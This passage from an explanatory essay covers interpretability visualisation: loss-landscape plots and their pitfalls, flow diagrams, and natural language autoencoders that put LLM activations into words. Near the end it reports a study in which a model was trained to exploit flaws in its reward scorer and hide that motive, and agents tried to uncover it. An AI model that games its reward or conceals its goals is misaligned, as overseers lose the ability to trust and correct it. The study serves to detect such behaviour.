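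The metaphor misleads about the number of directions. Real ground has two horizontal directions, while a network has one for every weight, so a plot can show only a slice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, start from the trained weights θ*, choose two random directions δ and η, and plot

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

Here L is the loss, and α and β set how far to move in each direction.

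The scale of the weights can distort a plot of loss against weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the input is 1, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have a loss of zero. Raising the second weight by 0.1 increases the loss to 0.01 for (1, 1) and to 1 for (10, 0.1), so the valley around (10, 0.1) looks much sharper.

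Li and colleagues correct for this by scaling each part of the random direction to the size of the corresponding weights. In the example, the second weight would then change by 10 percent in both networks, and both losses would rise to 0.01.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with small and large batches of examples. Without the correction, the small-batch solution looked flatter or sharper than the large-batch one depending on whether training penalized large weights, but small batches gave better results on new images either way. With the correction, flatter solutions generally did better on new images.

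The best-known plots in "Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" show the loss of a 56-layer network as a smooth bowl when the network has skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, and as jagged terrain when it does not. This fits the experience that very deep networks without such connections are hard to train.

A plot of the loss can show a smooth bowl even if training hasn't reached a minimum. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 3 in two directions and −1 in a third, so it rises in the first two and falls in the third. A slice along a direction that mixes the three equally has a curvature of (3 + 3 − 1)/3, or about 1.7. The plot would show a bowl, although the point is a saddle.

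In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) trained a 56-layer network with 855,770 parameters. Random slices of its loss landscape showed a minimum, but slices along the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature showed a saddle, with curvatures of 5,007.9 and −16.4. They also built an artificial saddle with 1,000 upward directions and somewhat fewer downward ones. Only about 0.5 percent of 10,000 random slices showed it as a saddle.

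Li and colleagues had anticipated the problem and measured the curvatures across their plots. Where the surface looked like a bowl, the downward curvatures were tiny compared with the upward ones. Böttcher and Wheeler's first network fits this finding, with a ratio of about 0.3 percent. In a second, larger network, the ratio was nearly 6 percent, and following the downward direction cut the training loss by more than 90 percent. However, the new weights did badly on test images.

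Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using the flatness of a random slice to judge how well a model will handle new data. *LoopCTR* (2026) does something close to this. It compares three versions of a click-prediction model and treats the wider valleys of the better versions as a "geometric explanation" of their performance. The plots correct for the scale of the weights, but they are still random slices. Comparing three models also can't show that wide valleys cause good performance.

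Random slices are even less suitable for drawing the path of training, because they capture almost none of the movement. Plotting one random direction against the line from the initial to the final weights also makes the path look artificially straight. Li and colleagues used PCA to choose the two directions in which the weights moved most, and these captured 40 to 90 percent of the variation.

The metaphor is more reliable when researchers use it to name a structure they have defined mathematically. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) studies losses such as

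L(x₁, x₂) = γx₁²/2 − x₂

The "river" is the line x₁ = 0. If γ is 100, a step of 0.1 away from the river raises the loss by 0.5, and the same step downstream lowers it by 0.1. A training method therefore has to avoid bouncing between the banks while it moves slowly downstream. The paper also cites a result by Wen and colleagues on an artificial language model, in which predictable tokens correspond to the flat directions and uncertain tokens to the steep ones. The argument depends on the equations, though a picture of a river may help a reader follow it.

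### Flow diagrams

A flow diagram, or Sankey diagram, shows quantities as bands that split and merge like streams of water. The width of a band represents an amount, and the total entering a point equals the total leaving it.

A flow diagram works well for showing how cases divide into groups. In a diagram of 1,000 past loans, the band for the 160 borrowers that a screening model flagged splits into 80 who defaulted and 80 who repaid. The band for the other 840 splits into 20 who defaulted and 820 who repaid. Each borrower goes into only one branch at each split, so the branches' widths always add up to the width of the original band.

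Unlike water, the numbers inside a network can cancel each other out and be copied in full. In the loan model, the first applicant's income adds 5 to the first internal unit and their debt subtracts 2, which leaves 3. A flow diagram would show bands with widths of 5 and 2 entering the unit and a band of 3 leaving it, as though 4 had leaked out. A band can't have a negative width, so the diagram would also need a colour or pattern to mark the debt as a subtraction. Branching bands would suggest that a unit divides its activation among later units, when it can pass the full activation to each of them.

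Attention looks more like a flow, because each head's weights for a given token add up to 1. But when a diagram draws those weights as bands, the widest band may carry almost no information. In "Well, Sally smiled", for example, a head may give most of its weight to the comma but take almost no information from it.

The form of a chart can change what people see in the same numbers. In experiments published in 1999, Jeff Zacks and Barbara Tversky found that people tend to describe bars as comparing separate groups and lines as showing a trend. Their charts were much simpler than a loss landscape or a flow diagram. A band in a flow diagram could plausibly lead readers to assume that nothing is lost along the way, but that would need its own test.

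### Why new metaphors are rare

Wu and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom introduce new visual metaphors because models are already hard to understand, and an unfamiliar design would give the reader one more thing to learn.

This is a conjecture. Their survey counted types of chart but did not measure how familiar the charts were or how hard readers found them, and it had no category for new metaphors. Of the 1,000 paths in their count, 103 pass through diagrams of nodes and links, 94 through heatmaps and 276 through "other" views, some of which may be original designs. Standard charts may also be popular for simpler reasons. For example, they suit the performance scores that most papers report, and developers can make them with existing software.

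A direct test would give people the same information in a familiar and an unfamiliar design, then measure their accuracy at first and again after practice. Experiments with GROVE came close to the first half of this test by comparing its graph of answers with a plain list, and the better display depended on the task. So an unfamiliar design can be worth learning for one task but a hindrance for another. The experiments didn't follow people over weeks of using the graph.

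Specialized designs can be justified when the information has no familiar shape. TensorFlow Playground, for example, departed from the usual network diagram by putting heatmaps inside the units, which show something that circles and lines can't. Experts who use a tool every week can also spend longer learning it than someone who sees one chart about a loan. Spinner and colleagues observe, however, that specialized research systems allow thorough investigation but transfer poorly to other data and models, while general tools work almost anywhere but support only shallow analysis.

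### Text instead of pictures: natural language autoencoders

Instead of looking for a better picture, researchers can have a language model describe the activations in words. Anthropic published a method for this in May 2026, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h from a middle or late layer and writes a text z about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average of

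|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's answer. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of texts and activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This formula does not require the text to make sense to a person. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. The reconstructions capture 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60 to 80 percent after the main training.

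The texts can be informative. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the text contained information the model uses, though the change often worked badly or not at all.

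Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this motive. AI agents then investigated the model to find the motive behind its odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents using the paper's method succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

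That is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The method mainly helped them connect an odd habit to the motive and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. The results also depended on the choice of layer, as verbalizers trained on a later layer named specific habits but not the motive. When the agents could search the pretraining data, which included documents about the supposed flaws, searching worked well and the texts gave no further benefit.

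In the rabbit example, the text also falsely stated that the prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Readers can check such claims against the prompt, but they have no comparable source for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens. Deleting true claims from a text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

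Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't make every sentence true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with texts from 40 conversations. The correct text won all 320 comparisons with texts about other activations. It won only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent versions of itself in which one, two or four claims were falsified, where guessing would win half. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that one part of a sentence may be enough to identify the activation, while the rest goes untested. The paper contrasts this with the interventions in the Dallas example, which tested the explanation directly. Yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that users still rely mainly on reconstruction.

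Two groups have tried to reduce the false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored a text by the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of by one reconstruction. In three model families, the texts remained as useful, and false claims increased less during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had another language model reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. This made the texts substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague.

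Bazzani and Mossing also found that after the first 100 steps of training, the texts became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take about 5 million. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed for reading by averaging the activations over up to 256 tokens and describing the average. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented a fact, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage, but harder to recover a secret word that was detectable mainly at one point in the transcript.

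This kind of text describes what one activation contains. It doesn't show which part of the activation led to a particular sentence, how the model combines information across layers or what procedure it follows. It also has no equivalent of the error nodes in an attribution graph, so readers can't tell from the text that the reconstruction misses 20 to 40 percent of the variance.
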